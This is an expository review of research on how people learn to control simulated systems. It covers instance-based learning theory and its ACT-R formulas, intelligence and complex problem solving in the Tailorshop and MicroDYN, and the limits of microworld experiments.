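The medical students had an explanation of the heart, even if it was wrong. People can also run a system without any explanation, by remembering what they did in similar situations and how it turned out. Cleotilde Gonzalez, Javier Lerch and Christian Lebiere built a theory on this idea in 2003 and tested it with a simulated water purification plant. They call a remembered case an instance, which consists of a situation, the decision made in it and the result.

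### Twenty-two tanks and five pumps

Gonzalez and Quesada (2003) describe the plant in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making: The Recognition Process*. Pipes connect its 22 tanks in short chains, and water has to reach the end of its chain before a deadline. The player does not know when or where water will arrive, or how much. Each tank has two pumps, but only five pumps in the whole plant can run at once. When one stops, ten simulated minutes pass before the player can start it again or start another in its place. The simulated clock runs from 2 to 10 o'clock in eight minutes of real time.

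The plant is a disguised version of a job at the United States Postal Service, whose operators decide which sorting machines to run so that mail is ready for dispatch. In both jobs, each decision is simple but uses up capacity that another decision may need. Pumping a gallon takes two simulated minutes, so a tank holding 27 gallons takes almost an hour to empty. A player who empties it first may have no pump free for a smaller amount of water that still has to pass through three more tanks.

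In preliminary experiments, people got about 76 percent of the water through on time in their first run and leveled off at about 95 percent after more than 50 runs. Gonzalez and Quesada then had 64 students play 18 runs over three days, with the water always arriving in the same pattern, and compared each decision with the corresponding one in the previous run.

The students' decisions became more alike from run to run as their scores improved. Students who repeated themselves more also tended to score higher, although this accounted for only about 19 percent of the differences in their scores. The 12 best players made similar decisions from the start, while the 12 worst took several runs to do so. Students also learned to open pumps earlier in long chains, where the water has farther to go, and later in short ones.

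Gonzalez and Quesada assume that the students reused past decisions. But the water always arrived in the same way, so a student who followed a fixed rule would also have made the same decisions every time. An earlier experiment makes the fixed-rule explanation less likely. In *Learning Under High Cognitive Workload*, Lerch, Gonzalez and Lebiere (1999) compared standard scheduling rules with the decisions of 33 players in a similar task. One rule is to start with the tank that has the least time to spare. For example, a tank that needs 54 minutes of pumping and has an hour until its deadline has six minutes to spare.

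Players followed these rules less closely as the days went by, and the decline was larger in the group that learned more. That group had spent the first two days on four slow runs, while the other group had done 12 fast ones in the same time. Lerch and colleagues think a slower pace leaves people more attention for storing what worked. The players may also have discovered better rules that the researchers did not test.

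### From recognition to feedback

Gonzalez (2012) divides each decision into five steps, which are easy to follow in the water plant:

1. Recognition: the player compares the tank on the screen with tanks they remember.
2. Judgment: the player estimates how well it would turn out to open the pump. If nothing similar comes to mind, the player uses a rule of thumb or guesses.
3. Choice: the player picks the option with the highest estimate.
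4. Execution: the player opens the pump.
5. Feedback: the player replaces the estimate with the actual result.

A player in a hurry cannot judge every tank, so Gonzalez and Lebiere, in *Instance-Based Cognitive Models of Decision-Making*, add that the order in which people consider their options affects what they choose. They compare the theory with one the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1995, in which people also choose what worked best in similar past cases. But the economists' theory does not explain why people remember some cases and not others.

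To explain that, Gonzalez and her colleagues borrowed from ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking. Lejarraga, Dutt and Gonzalez (2010), in *Instance-based Learning*, give a simplified version with three formulas. A case's activation measures how readily it comes to mind:

*activation = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …) + σ × ln((1 − γ) / γ)*

Here *t₁*, *t₂* and so on are the times since each encounter with the case, and *d* is the rate of decay. Cases the person met recently or often have the highest activation. The rest of the formula adds noise, because memory is unreliable. *γ* is a random number between 0 and 1, and *σ* sets the amount of noise.

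A case's chance of retrieval depends on its activation compared with that of the other cases for the same option:

*chance of retrieval = e^(activation / τ) / (sum of e^(activation / τ) over all cases for that option)*

The value of *τ* is *σ* times the square root of 2. The blended value of an option is then an average of the remembered results, weighted by these chances:

*blended value = chance₁ × result₁ + chance₂ × result₂ + …*

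### Three remembered cases

Suppose a player in run 17 is deciding whether to open a pump now or wait ten minutes. The player remembers three cases of opening a pump at a similar moment, and the result of each case is the number of gallons that met the deadline. The table uses a decay of 0.5 and a noise setting of 0.45, and leaves out the random part of the activation.

| Case | When the player met it | Gallons on time | Activation | Chance of retrieval |
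|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run 1 | 30 | −1.39 | 5.6% |
| B | Run 13 | 20 | −0.69 | 16.6% |
| C | Runs 8 and 16 | 10 | 0.29 | 77.8% |

Case C has the highest activation because the player met it twice, most recently in the last run. The blended value of opening the pump is 0.056 × 30 + 0.166 × 20 + 0.778 × 10, or about 12.8 gallons. If waiting has a blended value of 15 gallons, the player waits. A player with a perfect memory would have opened the pump, because doing so got through an average of 17.5 gallons over the four occasions. If waiting then gets 25 gallons through, the player stores this as a new case, which will raise the blended value of waiting next time.

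In the full theory, a case's activation also depends on how similar the case is to the present situation. If the tank had been much fuller in run 13 than it is now, a penalty would lower the activation of case B. A penalty of 0.5 would cut its chance of retrieval from 17 to 8 percent.

Researchers use very different values for decay and noise. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011) report in *Instance-Based Learning* that ACT-R's default decay is 0.5. Noise has no default, but it averages about 0.45 across many ACT-R studies. Lejarraga and colleagues got the best match to people's choices with a decay of 5 and noise of 1.5. A 2026 paper, *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (Malloy, Rajput and colleagues), gives defaults of 0.25 for decay and 0.5 for noise. It cites Gonzalez and Dutt, but its decay is half the ACT-R default they report.

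These settings change what the theory predicts. A case from the last run has about 1.7 times the weight of one from the run before with the ACT-R values, and about five times with the values that Lejarraga and colleagues found. With the latter values, opening the pump in the example would be worth only 10.4 gallons, because the player would rely almost entirely on the last run.

### How well the theory matches behavior

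For the water plant, a model based on the theory started by considering tanks at random and then learned from its own cases. It worked by combining many cases that were only slightly similar to the present one. Gonzalez and Lebiere report that its average scores over 18 runs matched people's closely, with an r² of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). But most models that improve quickly and then level off would produce a similar curve, so the match is weak evidence that people learn the way this model does.

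Predicting new choices is a harder test. Lejarraga and colleagues set the model's decay and noise using people's repeated choices in 60 problems, each offering a sure payment or a gamble. With the same settings, the model predicted behavior in 60 other problems better than any entry in an earlier forecasting contest. The winning entry was also based on remembered cases.

The same approach works in some games between two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Gonzalez and Lebiere describe ten pairs of people who both cooperated in 55 percent of rounds on average, and ten pairs of models that did so in 54 percent. In both groups, some pairs cooperated nearly all the time and others hardly ever did. Apart from the payoffs, the model had the same settings as an earlier version that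 played rock-paper-scissors.

### The sugar factory as a set of memories

The theory offers a simple explanation for why people can run Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory without being able to say how it works. A player may remember that when output was 7,000 tons, 800 workers brought it to the target. A few dozen such memories can be enough to improve control, but none contains the factory's equation. Gonzalez and Lebiere regard the memories as conscious knowledge, but not the activation and similarity that determine which ones come to mind.

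This does not fit easily with Dienes and Fahey's finding that players did about as well with outputs they did not recognize from training as with those they did. If each instance is conscious, recognizing the output should help. Perhaps blending explains the finding, since several faint memories could together lead the player to a good workforce even if none were strong enough for the player to recognize the output.

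The simplest memory model of the factory is a lookup table that lists situations and the workforce that succeeded in each. According to Gonzalez and Lebiere, Dienes and Fahey built an instance-based model and a rule-based model, and the rule-based model matched human behavior better. This is surprising because their participants did much worse with outputs they had not seen in training.

Wallach and Lebiere later built an ACT-R model that needed only a rule of thumb to get started and a rule to retrieve past cases. Gonzalez and Lebiere report that it matched people at least as well as both earlier models. Wallach and Lebiere also tried their approach on Broadbent's transport system, which has two inputs and two outputs that can take any value in a range. A player rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so a plain lookup table would be of little use. The model started with the cases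 each participant had met while exploring the system and blended them to choose its inputs. Its errors on six problems followed the human pattern fairly well, with an r² of 0.73.

### Rules and causal models as rivals

A small example shows how the rival accounts differ. Suppose a player of the sugar factory, whose target is 9,000 tons, remembers two successes. Setting the workforce to 800 succeeded when output was 7,000 tons, and setting it to 1,000 succeeded when output was 11,000 tons. The player now faces outputs that are new to them.

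| What the player relies on | Workforce when output is 9 | Workforce when output is 3 | Can predict the effect of any workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | A guess | A guess | No |
| Blended cases | 9 | Between 8 and 10 | No |
| Rule of going halfway to the target | 9 | 6 | Not directly |
| The factory's equation | 9 | 6 | Yes |

The correct answers are 9 and 6. Blending works when the new output lies between the remembered ones, because the right workforce also lies between the remembered workforces. It fails when output is 3, because an average of 8 and 10 cannot be as low as 6. The rule works in both cases. Only someone who knows the equation, a causal model of the factory, can also predict what would happen with the wrong number of workers.

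Dienes and Fahey's results look most like the lookup table in the sugar factory task, but more like a rule in the easier computer person task. Taatgen and Wallach likewise argue that a task's structure determines whether people learn rules or instances, and that instances dominate in the sugar factory. Geddes found that the learner's goal matters too. The evidence therefore favors a mixture of memory and rules over a theory in which people only store cases.

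Researchers who study planning make a similar distinction. In model-based reinforcement learning, a learner works out what each action leads to and uses this knowledge to plan. *The Cognitive Substrates of Model-Based Learning* compares this approach with instance-based learning and tries to reconcile the two by using ACT-R's memory for planning.

It can be hard to tell these accounts apart, partly because the researcher decides what an instance contains. If a player stores only that 800 workers met the target, the memory is useless once the target changes. If the player stores that 800 workers raised output from 7,000 to 9,000 tons, the memory may help with a different target. A player with enough memories of this kind would have much of the information in the equation. Unless researchers fix what an instance contains in advance, they can adjust the theory to fit either good or poor performance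 in new situations.

### Late results and unfamiliar situations

The theory depends on people connecting a result with the decision that caused it. In the water plant, a player may open and close a dozen pumps before missing a deadline, and then has to work out which of those decisions caused the failure. Gonzalez and Quesada suggest that this difficulty is why people can gain reasonable control of a system but stop improving before they can run it really well. The model that matched people's scores in the plant also learned to make little use of feedback.

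It is possible to learn from late feedback if there is enough of it. Gonzalez and Lebiere describe a backgammon model that found out only at the end of each game, which could take 100 moves or more, whether it had won. It broke each position into features, such as a blocked path, and remembered how often each had led to a win. The model needed about 100 games to play fairly well and 1,000 to nearly match a strong program. Someone in charge of a real plant or a fishery may never get that many attempts.

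Unfamiliar situations are a more basic difficulty for learning from memory. The water arrived in the same pattern in all 18 runs, which is ideal for this kind of learning, but Gonzalez and Quesada admit that such regularity is uncommon in the real world. They expect past cases to help less as events become harder to predict. Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere built a preliminary instance-based model for the beer game. The same limit may apply there, because Fu and Gonzalez's players improved at the game while facing a recurring pattern of demand.

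The theory also suggests why practice transfers poorly to other tasks. A player who moves from a computer person to a transport system sees different words and numbers, so few of the old cases seem similar, even if the equation is the same. But the theory does not explain why people failed when Berry and Broadbent told them how the two tasks were related, or why Geddes's pattern seekers succeeded. To do so, it would need to explain how people decide which similarities matter. Gonzalez (2023) acknowledges that significant research gaps must be filled before such models can represent human decisions more accurately.

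### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now want to combine the theory with AI. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) discuss it as a way to help people and machines adapt to each other. Malloy and colleagues use it to decide how much computing an AI model should use on a question. Their AI model improves its answer in repeated steps, and an instance-based model sets the number of steps by retrieving similar past questions and how well each number worked. This work applies a theory of human memory to a machine, so it does not test whether people think that way.

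Lou and colleagues apply the theory to emergencies in their simulation of subway flooding. Their model represents a dispatcher who learns only from remembered cases, and they look for moments when people behave differently from it. People first learned the task, then became overconfident. After an accident, they greatly overestimated the risk, then gradually settled down. The model stayed steady after the accident, so Lou and colleagues conclude that people's reaction came from a psychological bias that overrode memory.

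That conclusion depends on how quickly memories decay in the model. In the water plant example, the case from the last run had 78 percent of the weight with a decay of 0.5, but it would have 96 percent with the settings that Lejarraga and colleagues found. A dispatcher with such a short memory would overreact to one accident even without a separate bias. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by estimating each person's decay from decisions before the accident and using it to predict that person's decisions afterward.

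Lou and colleagues propose running such a model beside real dispatchers to detect irrational decisions as they happen. But a dispatcher may depart from the model's prediction for a good reason, such as the first report of a failed pump. With no similar case to draw on, the model would keep making its usual prediction, which could be wrong.

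## Whether intelligence tests predict control of simulated systems

People with the same amount of practice in a microworld often differ widely in how well they run it. Intelligence test scores hardly predicted who would do well as mayor of Lohhausen, and other early studies also found correlations close to zero. According to Dörner and Funke, success in Lohhausen depended instead on staying calm when things got difficult and on switching easily between analyzing details and looking at the whole. The pioneers of this research argued that intelligence tests don't measure the ability to manage complex situations, because the test problems are short, static and fully explained. Dörner called this separate ability operative intelligence.

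Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, reply that near-zero correlations with intelligence test scores cannot establish a new ability. A microworld score may be unrelated to intelligence because it measures something else or because it is unreliable. The early researchers would also have had to show that people who do well in one microworld do well in others, and that their scores predict success in real life.

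### Why the first correlations were so low

Most early studies scored a single run of a single simulation, which makes the scores unreliable. Unreliable scores weaken any correlation:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)*

If the true correlation is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.9 for the intelligence test and 0.3 for the microworld, the observed correlation will be about 0.26. With 48 participants, as in the Lohhausen study, that would not be statistically significant.

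The participants who played mayor of Lohhausen were also students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population. If intelligence and performance correlate at 0.5 among people in general, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a group whose intelligence scores are half as spread out.

Süß and Kretzschmar add that many studies used the wrong kind of intelligence score. A general score combines reasoning with abilities such as memorizing lists and doing simple tasks quickly, which are of little use in running a simulated town or factory. Including them weakens the correlation between the score and control performance. A score for reasoning alone should predict control better, because players need to work out what affects what and what a decision will lead to.

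### A shirt factory with hidden links

Many of the studies that tested these objections used the Tailorshop, a simulated company that makes and sells shirts. Dörner designed it with the help of a business expert. In the version that Süß used, the player sets ten variables each month, such as the price of shirts, and the computer calculates 17 others. For example, higher wages increase workers' motivation, which increases shirt production. The player's score is the company's total assets after 12 months.

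Researchers normally hide the links between the variables from players. In 1981, Wiebke Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer gave some players a diagram of the links and left others to find them. Intelligence scores were related to success only among players who had the diagram. One explanation is that the diagram makes the task more like an intelligence test, in which people reason from information in front of them. Players without the diagram must first decide what to look for.

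Later work suggests that intelligence also helps people find hidden links. Wüstenberg, Greiff and Funke (2012), in *Complex problem solving — More than reasoning?*, describe a 2005 experiment by Kröner, Plass and Leutner with a simulated machine called MultiFlux. Reasoning correlated at 0.55 with what people learned while the links were hidden, and at 0.48 with how well they controlled the machine after they saw the correct diagram.

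### Reasoning and knowledge in two simulations

Süß and Kretzschmar report two studies designed to avoid the earlier problems. In the first, from 1990, 137 Berlin high school students spent hours on a broad intelligence test and then ran two versions of the Tailorshop. Results in the two versions correlated at 0.67, so the combined score was fairly reliable.

In the second study, 152 university students ran a forestry company called FSYS for 50 simulated months. FSYS has 85 variables. Its trees, pests and fertilizers have invented names, so knowing about real forests gives players little advantage. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with success.

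| Measure | Tailorshop | Forestry company |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Memory for lists and patterns | −0.03 | Not tested |
| Creativity | 0.22 | Not tested |
| General intelligence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Working memory | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Knowledge of economics or forestry | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge of the simulation itself | 0.51 | 0.51 |

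Reasoning was the only mental ability in the intelligence tests that helped predict success after the researchers accounted for the others. In the Tailorshop, it explained about 12 percent of the differences in success, compared with 5 percent for general intelligence. General intelligence predicted success better in the forestry study, but there the researchers calculated it only from tests of reasoning and speed. Working memory, the ability to hold and process information at the same time, predicted success about as well as reasoning, but using both barely improved the prediction.

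Knowledge mattered more than reasoning in the Tailorshop. Students' scores on tests of their knowledge of economics and the factory together accounted for 34 percent of the differences in their success. Once the researchers took this knowledge into account, reasoning had no significant direct effect. Students who reasoned well seem to have done better mainly because they knew more about the factory before they took charge.

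Not all of this knowledge came from everyday life, since the students had explored an earlier version of the Tailorshop a year before. Just before the knowledge test, they also had two guided practice months, and two thirds of them got another half hour to explore the factory or study its diagram. The published analysis combines these groups, so it does not show whether the diagram changed how much reasoning mattered. In the forestry study, the students took the test about the simulation only after running the company, so they may have learned the answers by running it successfully.

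The Tailorshop results differ from those of the sugar factory, where people could improve their control without getting better at answering questions about the system. Süß and Kretzschmar suggest that a realistic business encourages people to use what they know and form explicit theories, while people running the sugar factory rely more on trial and error.

A 1996 study of three large simulations found no good evidence of a separate ability to solve complex problems. Success in one simulation correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with success in another, and intelligence explained almost everything the results had in common. Microworlds may still add something to intelligence tests. In a 2001 study of police officers, Kersting found that success in two simulations explained about 4 percent of the differences in job performance that neither intelligence nor knowledge of the simulations could explain.

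### Many small systems instead of one large one

Running a large simulation for longer does not add separate measurements of a player's performance. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, point out that a Tailorshop player could in principle set everything perfectly in the first of the 12 months and then get a perfect score every month without doing anything more. Wüstenberg and colleagues compare such a simulation to an intelligence test with one item and many questions about it.

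Their alternative, MicroDYN, gives each person eight to ten unrelated systems, with about five minutes for each. A system has up to three inputs, which the person can change, and up to three outputs. In one example, a handball coach chooses how much of trainings A, B and C to give a team, and the outputs are motivation, power of throw and exhaustion. People can't tell from the names what each training does.

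The equations are of the same kind as those behind Funke's earlier systems. With weights made up for illustration, the handball team might follow these rules:

*motivation (next round) = motivation + 2 × A*

*power of throw (next round) = power of throw + 2 × B*

*exhaustion (next round) = exhaustion + B − 2 × C*

As in Funke's earlier experiments, the coach first explores the system and draws a causal diagram. The best way to find the links is to vary one input at a time and leave the others at zero.

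| Training given | Motivation | Power of throw | Exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B = 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| C = 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |

The first three rounds reveal every link. A coach who tried only the last combination would see all three outputs rise without knowing which training was responsible.

The coach then sees the correct diagram and has four rounds to reach given targets. If the targets are to raise motivation and power of throw by 4 each and leave exhaustion unchanged, setting A to 2, B to 2 and C to 1 reaches them in one round.

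Some MicroDYN outputs also change by themselves, like the water level in a draining bathtub. A person can detect this by leaving every input at zero for a round. *Shedding Light on the Still Fuzzy Relationship Between Intelligence and Complex Problem Solving* (Weise, 2024) describes a study by Lotz and colleagues in which students did this in only 10 to 13 percent of rounds, in systems where it was needed. They learned much more readily to vary one input at a time, and the share of rounds in which they did so rose from 47 to 71 percent over five simpler systems. More intelligent students used both strategies more often from the start.

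### What MicroDYN adds to a reasoning test

Wüstenberg and colleagues (2012) gave MicroDYN and a reasoning test to 222 university students. MicroDYN helped predict their school grades even after accounting for reasoning. Similar studies have followed, and Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?*, estimate that the gain is typically 5 percent of the variation in grades. According to Funke and colleagues, the gain in the 2012 study came only from how well students explored and understood the systems, and how well they then controlled them did not improve the prediction.

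The reasoning test in that study consisted entirely of visual patterns. Someone good with numbers but poor at patterns would get a low reasoning score, so MicroDYN might seem to measure a new ability when it only measured another part of intelligence. Funke and colleagues note that the gain often disappears when researchers account for reasoning or general ability, especially when they measure intelligence broadly.

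*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 47 studies with 13,740 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and success in simulated systems was 0.43. This is well above the zero correlation found in early studies, but it leaves most of the differences in success unexplained. The correlation averaged 0.34 for large simulations like the Tailorshop and almost 0.6 for sets of small systems like MicroDYN.

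Performance on small systems may correlate more strongly with intelligence because the scores are more reliable, or because the tasks are more like those in intelligence tests. Weise reports that the pattern remained when Stadler and colleagues corrected for typical differences in reliability. This favors the second explanation, although an average correction may not fit every simulation. In the combined results, reasoning had a higher average correlation with performance than general intelligence did (0.47 compared with 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant, so the results do not clearly confirm that reasoning is the better predictor.

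Weise also cites four studies from 2005 to 2016 that measured general intelligence with broad sets of tests. They found correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 between intelligence and success in simulated systems. At the top of that range, intelligence would account for nearly three quarters of the differences in success, leaving little for a separate ability to explain.

### Problem solving in PISA 2012

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, brought small systems to a much larger audience. Its 2012 round tested problem solving with interactive tasks as well as static ones. Dörner and Funke explain that the designers needed many tasks that would fit into a school timetable, so students had to work out how to use simple ticket machines, mobile phones and MP3 players.

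Because students worked on computers, researchers could see how they explored as well as whether they succeeded. Weise describes an analysis of one task in which varying one thing at a time correlated at 0.67 with solving that task and at 0.61 with problem solving across a larger set of tasks. The strategy itself may not have made students better at the other tasks, since more intelligent students are also more likely to use it.

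The strategy seems to develop with practice, even during a test. *The Efficacy and Development of Students' Problem-Solving Strategies During Compulsory Schooling* analyzed the recorded moves of 4,371 Hungarian students aged 9 to 18 on MicroDYN tasks. Like several other studies, it identified a group of "rapid learners", who began without the strategy but used it more and more from task to task. For these students, the later tasks partly measure what they learned from the earlier ones.

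### Are small systems still complex?

Researchers originally called MicroDYN and similar tests "minimal complex systems" because they were looking for the simplest system that could still count as complex. Some later renamed the tests "multiple complex systems" and presented them as measures of complex problem solving in general. Funke, who had helped develop MicroDYN, became one of the main critics of this claim.

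The argument for small systems is that they measure people more consistently. In a 2014 reply to Funke, summarized by Schoppek and Fischer, Greiff and Martin argue that research with large microworlds has never identified a common ability behind people's results. The weak correlations between large simulations support this claim. In a 2006 study of 298 students, success in the Tailorshop correlated at only 0.10 with success in the forestry company. Results from different sets of small systems agree much better. Researchers comparing people and school systems comparing students need scores that would be similar on another day with other tasks.

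Critics reply that people's scores on different small systems agree because the systems are so alike. Funke and colleagues point out that varying one thing at a time solves nearly every MicroDYN task. In the 2012 study, use of this strategy correlated almost perfectly with knowledge of the systems (0.97 after correction for measurement error). On this view, MicroDYN measures a mixture of intelligence and skill at running simple experiments.

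The same strategy is of little use in the Tailorshop. A player who changed each of the ten inputs separately would need ten of the twelve months to try each one once, while also running the company. Funke (2014), in *Analysis of minimal complex systems and complex problem solving require different forms*, argues that players of large simulations have to rely on what they already know. They may guess that a "Machine 100" makes twice as many shirts as a "Machine 50". MicroDYN is designed without such clues, although using them well may be a large part of solving real problems.

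Schoppek and Fischer add that MicroDYN has no conflicting goals and few side effects, and that its four rounds of control are too few for changes over time to have much effect. They still consider it a useful test of how people discover causes and use them to plan.

In 2015, Greiff and colleagues gave 339 students the Tailorshop and three sets of small systems, and concluded that the small systems were more valid. Funke and colleagues object that the comparison was uneven because it used a single run of the Tailorshop but 28 small tasks. After controlling for reasoning, the correlation with science grades was 0.13 for MicroDYN, one of the sets of small systems, and 0.12 for the Tailorshop, and neither was statistically significant. In other studies, the Tailorshop correlated at 0.22 and 0.29 with ratings of job performance after the same correction, while MicroDYN was only weakly related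 to income and days of training.

The critics are right that a good MicroDYN score does not show that someone can manage a company or a town. Large simulations have not established a general ability either, since a good Tailorshop score does not show that someone can manage a forest. Schoppek and Fischer suggest testing whether MicroDYN predicts success in larger or faster-changing microworlds. Weise cites a 2017 experiment in which they began to test this. People who more often left every input at zero in MicroDYN were also better at controlling a different simulated system, with a correlation of 0.46. This is encouraging, but the correlation alone does not show whether the strategy carried over or more intelligent people did better at both.

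### When intelligence matters most

Weise's research offers another reason why the correlations vary so much. According to an older hypothesis, intelligence matters most when people know something about a problem but not everything, because even a clever person has little to reason from without relevant knowledge, while a less clever person who knows enough can apply a familiar method.

Weise and colleagues tested this with five MicroDYN systems. They measured what students knew about exploring by the share of rounds in which the students varied one thing at a time. This share grew over the five systems, and the correlation between intelligence and success first rose and then fell, as predicted. This pattern did not appear in an earlier test with a large simulation.

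The hypothesis could help explain why the same intelligence test predicts success well in one microworld and poorly in another. But in this experiment, students gained knowledge by moving from one system to the next, so fatigue or differences between the systems might also have affected the correlations. A stronger test would be to teach the strategy to some students beforehand and compare how well intelligence predicts success in each group.

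## How far microworld results can be trusted

Someone who runs the Tailorshop well may do badly in a simulated forest, and generalizing from a simulation to a real company is an even larger step. *Experiments with computer-simulated microworlds* (Dörner and Brehmer, 1993) makes the best-known argument for taking that step. It compares the laboratory to a narrow strait and field research to a "deep blue sea", and presents simulations as an escape from both.

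Field researchers often start from an accident and work backward. Güss and colleagues, who studied Winfire in the Philippines, explain that a mistake can look obvious to people who know the outcome, even if nobody could have foreseen it. A sound decision can also end badly, and an accident that involves many people and machines may have no single cause. Laboratory experiments avoid these problems, but critics have long objected that their materials are abstract and, in a phrase quoted in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, "only marginally real". In a microworld, everyone starts from the same position and the computer records every decision, yet the situation still develops and responds to those decisions.

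Funke points out that researchers control only the starting values of a microworld. After the first decision, each participant faces a different situation, partly of their own making. Dörner and Brehmer concluded that researchers should stop looking for laws that link a stimulus to a response. Funke disagrees, because researchers can still assign people to different conditions and compare the groups, as Brehmer did with delays.

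Dörner also distrusted averages. He imagined green turtles that follow a simple program as they drive through pipes and polish them. Scientists calculate that the color of a light explains 15 percent of the variation in the turtles' behavior. A researcher's child, who has watched the turtles for a long time while playing, comes up with a good model of them. Funke replies that this is an objection to one statistical technique, and that experiments can also test models of how behavior unfolds step by step. Dörner's warning still matters because a weak overall correlation in the sugar factory seems to have hidden two kinds of player.

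### Learning the task, matching the job and taking it seriously

A simulation's design determines whether it combines the strengths of laboratory and field. To judge this, Dörner and Funke use three dimensions proposed by the cognitive scientist Wayne Gray. Tractability is how little training people need to use the simulation. Correspondence is high if the simulation reproduces many aspects of one real task, and low if it reproduces one aspect of many tasks. Engagement is how seriously people take the simulation.

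Choco Fine, the chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables, illustrates all three. In *Comparing Business Experts and Novices in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Edelstein and colleagues (2017) gave people about half an hour to get used to the simulation. Even so, three participants were $3 billion in debt in the first month, probably because of typing mistakes, and the researchers excluded them. Small business owners rated the realism of its parts between 3.1 and 3.8 out of 5, so it looked fairly plausible to them, but their ratings don't show that it behaves like a real company. A fifth of the participants spent less than ten minutes on the first two months combined, which may mean that some were quick and others weren't trying very hard.

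People engage much more with some microworlds than with others. Some participants in Dörner's simulations developed headaches, while 13 of the 66 people who ran the sugar factory online barely changed the computer's random suggestions. If people are not trying, their mistakes are weak evidence of what they understand.

### What counts as a good score

Nobody knows the best way to run Lohhausen, so researchers could only compare its mayors with one another. For smaller systems, they can use a better standard, the best result a computer can find. In *Optimization as an Analysis Tool for Human Complex Problem Solving*, Sager, Barth and colleagues took the Tailorshop records of 174 people and set up a separate optimization problem for each person in each of the 12 months, 2,088 in all, to find the best result still possible. If that result is $500,000 before a decision and $450,000 after it,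 the decision has cost $50,000, however badly the company was already doing. But the calculation is difficult because a search can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

Even without a perfect standard for judging performance, the choice of score affects the results. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, scored the same Tailorshop runs by 158 employees in two ways. One score was the total change in the company's value. The other was the number of months, from the second to the twelfth, in which the value rose. The two scores correlated at only 0.13. For example, a company that grows a little every month but collapses in the last one does very well on the second score and terribly on the first.

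The table shows how each score correlated with other measures. For the middle column, the researchers limited the most extreme monthly values, which came from seven people, before calculating the total change.

| | Total change | Total change, extremes limited | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in a space-flight simulation | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning test | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
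| Supervisor's rating | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The scores of seven people were thus enough to hide most of the link between the Tailorshop and the other simulation. Extreme scores are common in microworlds because early mistakes compound. Suppose two companies each start with a value of 100, and one loses 20 in the first month. If both then grow by 10 percent a month for 11 months, the company that lost 20 ends at 228 and the other at 285. The gap has grown from 20 to 57, although the managers did equally well in every month after the first.

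Averages can also mislead in the beer game. In the 2023 replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment, one group of players could see how much stock the other links in the supply chain had. At one of the two universities, this lowered the median variance of orders from 31 to 20, according to figures that Jiang and colleagues reproduce. But the average variance rose from 1,148 to 4,647, presumably because a few players placed enormous orders. A researcher who looked only at averages could have concluded that the information made orders more variable.

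Funke suggests running the simulation with nobody in charge, to see how much of the result comes from the system itself. He also recommends resetting it more often, so that people get several chances from comparable starting points. Separate runs also give a more accurate estimate of reliability. Danner and colleagues estimated the reliability of the growth score at 0.96, but they treated the months of one run as separate measurements, a practice that Funke and colleagues later criticized in another study. *Beyond IQ* (Danner, Hagemann and colleagues, 2011) reports that when people in earlier studies ran the same simulation several times, their results correlated at only 0.37 to 0.62. Some of that inconsistency comes from learning, since people are no longer beginners on their second run.

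### One simulation and a few dozen people

Results may also depend on the simulation used. *Oh no, the forest is burning!* compared how people from different cultures solved problems in Winfire, which rewards quick action, and in a cold-storage simulation, which rewards caution. The researchers chose opposite tasks to avoid favoring one culture, and they found cultural differences only under high uncertainty. If they had used only one simulation, they might have concluded that culture always matters or that it never does.

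Success in one microworld is a poor guide to success in another, but most people can still make the same mistake in both. Sterman's players, for example, neglected orders they had already placed, both in the beer game and in a simulated economy. Findings about common mistakes therefore have better support than rankings of individuals.

Small samples are a particular problem for rankings. *Beyond IQ* cites a study of 35 trainees whose success in a simulation correlated between 0.16 and 0.40 with their results on various exercises in an assessment center, where employers test job candidates. With 35 people, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.65. A study needs about 190 people to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2. Recruiting that many is easy for a short online puzzle but much harder for a two-hour simulation.

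### When experts take over

Most participants are students, who may fail only because they have no management experience. In the 2017 experiment, Güss and colleagues compared 25 small business owners with 49 business students and 66 psychology students, all of whom ran Choco Fine for up to 19 simulated months. The owners lost the least money and the psychology students the most, but only 9 percent of all participants finished with more than the $2.1 million they started with.

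The owners spent an average of 28 minutes on the first two months, compared with 20 for the business students and 18 for the psychology students. They also changed their advertising and staffing almost every month, while the students usually kept to a plan for two or three months. People who changed their staffing more often tended to end with more money.

The evidence that expertise caused the owners' better results is weak. The overall difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.049), and a second analysis comparing their balances over time found no significant differences. The owners were also about twice as old as the students, and the researchers did not measure participants' knowledge of business. Running a small shop may also not prepare someone to run a chocolate manufacturer. Most participants rarely paid for market research, and Güss and colleagues suggest that small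 business owners may not be used to needing it, because they talk to their customers directly.

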